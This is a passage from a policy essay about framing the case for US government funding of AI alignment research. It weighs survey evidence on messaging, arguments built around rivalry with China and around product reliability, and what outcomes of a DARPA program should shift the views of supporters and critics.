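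An older experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), tested the frames more directly by randomly giving Americans one of three short news articles or none. One urged investment to stay ahead of China, one warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and one made a similar warning but appealed to common humanity. The plain warning lowered agreement with spending more on military AI by 27%, while the other two articles changed little. The plain warning quoted Elon Musk and the appeal to humanity quoted Stephen Hawking, so the messenger may explain part of the difference between them. The article about staying ahead of China may have had little effect because readers had already heard its argument.

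*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would make people act. It showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which would be most and least likely to get them to do something like sign a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and existential risk came last. Yet in the AI Policy Institute's poll, 84% agreed that loss of control is a serious risk that Congress should address. People apparently accept the danger when asked about it, but wouldn't write to their representative about it. Arguments about jobs or children might prompt more letters, but they would naturally lead Congress to fund retraining or child protection rather than interpretability research.

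None of these surveys included a question about a budget for alignment. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues asked about funding in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, but for AI in general. People who read about AI as social progress supported funding more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. This is a slight reason to doubt that fear will increase support for spending, although readers might well have answered differently about money for controlling AI.

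A second alternative is to justify the funding as a way to make products reliable. The CAISI+ memo argues that safety research would protect the industry from an accident like the one at Three Mile Island, which set back nuclear power, and that shared safety tests could build confidence as NIST's encryption standards did. This argument suits an administration that dislikes regulation, and it doesn't depend on a foreign enemy. It also raises the problem of capabilities again, because a company should usually pay to make its own product reliable. The argument works best for tests that every developer needs but no single developer wants to pay for.

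The last alternative, a threat common to all states, would do the most to lower enmity. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries about hypothetical regulations. Respondents in five of the countries preferred international rules to national ones. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Americans are at least not hostile to the idea. In the 2019 survey, they thought cooperation with China was more likely on making AI share human values than on any of the other four issues, though they put the chance at only 48%.

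President Trump is harder to persuade. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he turned down cooperation with China on AI safety in early October, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. The China argument has an advantage in Washington because officials already use it. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of New America says that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The argument also works for opponents of safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

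Nobody has run an experiment on the appropriators and program managers who decide research budgets. Until someone does, advocates have reason to use security arguments where they are literally true, as with stolen model weights and biological weapons, and to argue for alignment on grounds of public safety.

### What would change people's minds?

Supporters of defense funding should reconsider if enough money became available elsewhere. If Congress appropriated $100 million a year for CAISI or a similar sum for NSF alignment grants, the field would have about as much as it can use for now, and the hazards of Pentagon money would be hard to justify. Supporters should also worry if AI Forge's contracts turn out to let the government block papers, or if the Pentagon uses the program's tests only to approve systems, never to stop them. A Chinese planning document that cited an American safety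 program as a reason to speed up would be even stronger evidence against defense funding, at least for programs of that size.

Critics should soften their objections if the opposite happens. The most persuasive event would probably be a DARPA-funded test that stopped a deployment commanders wanted, followed by another grant to the team that built the test. Critics who fear secrecy should look at whether outside developers, including Chinese ones, adopt the published methods. Those who fear a boost to capabilities should ask for results on models that stayed the same throughout, and for a record of how much more the military used those models afterward.

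Some critics object to helping armed forces at all, and no result from AI Forge will resolve that objection. Others object mainly to a Manhattan Project, and they could consistently support a small, open DARPA program now.
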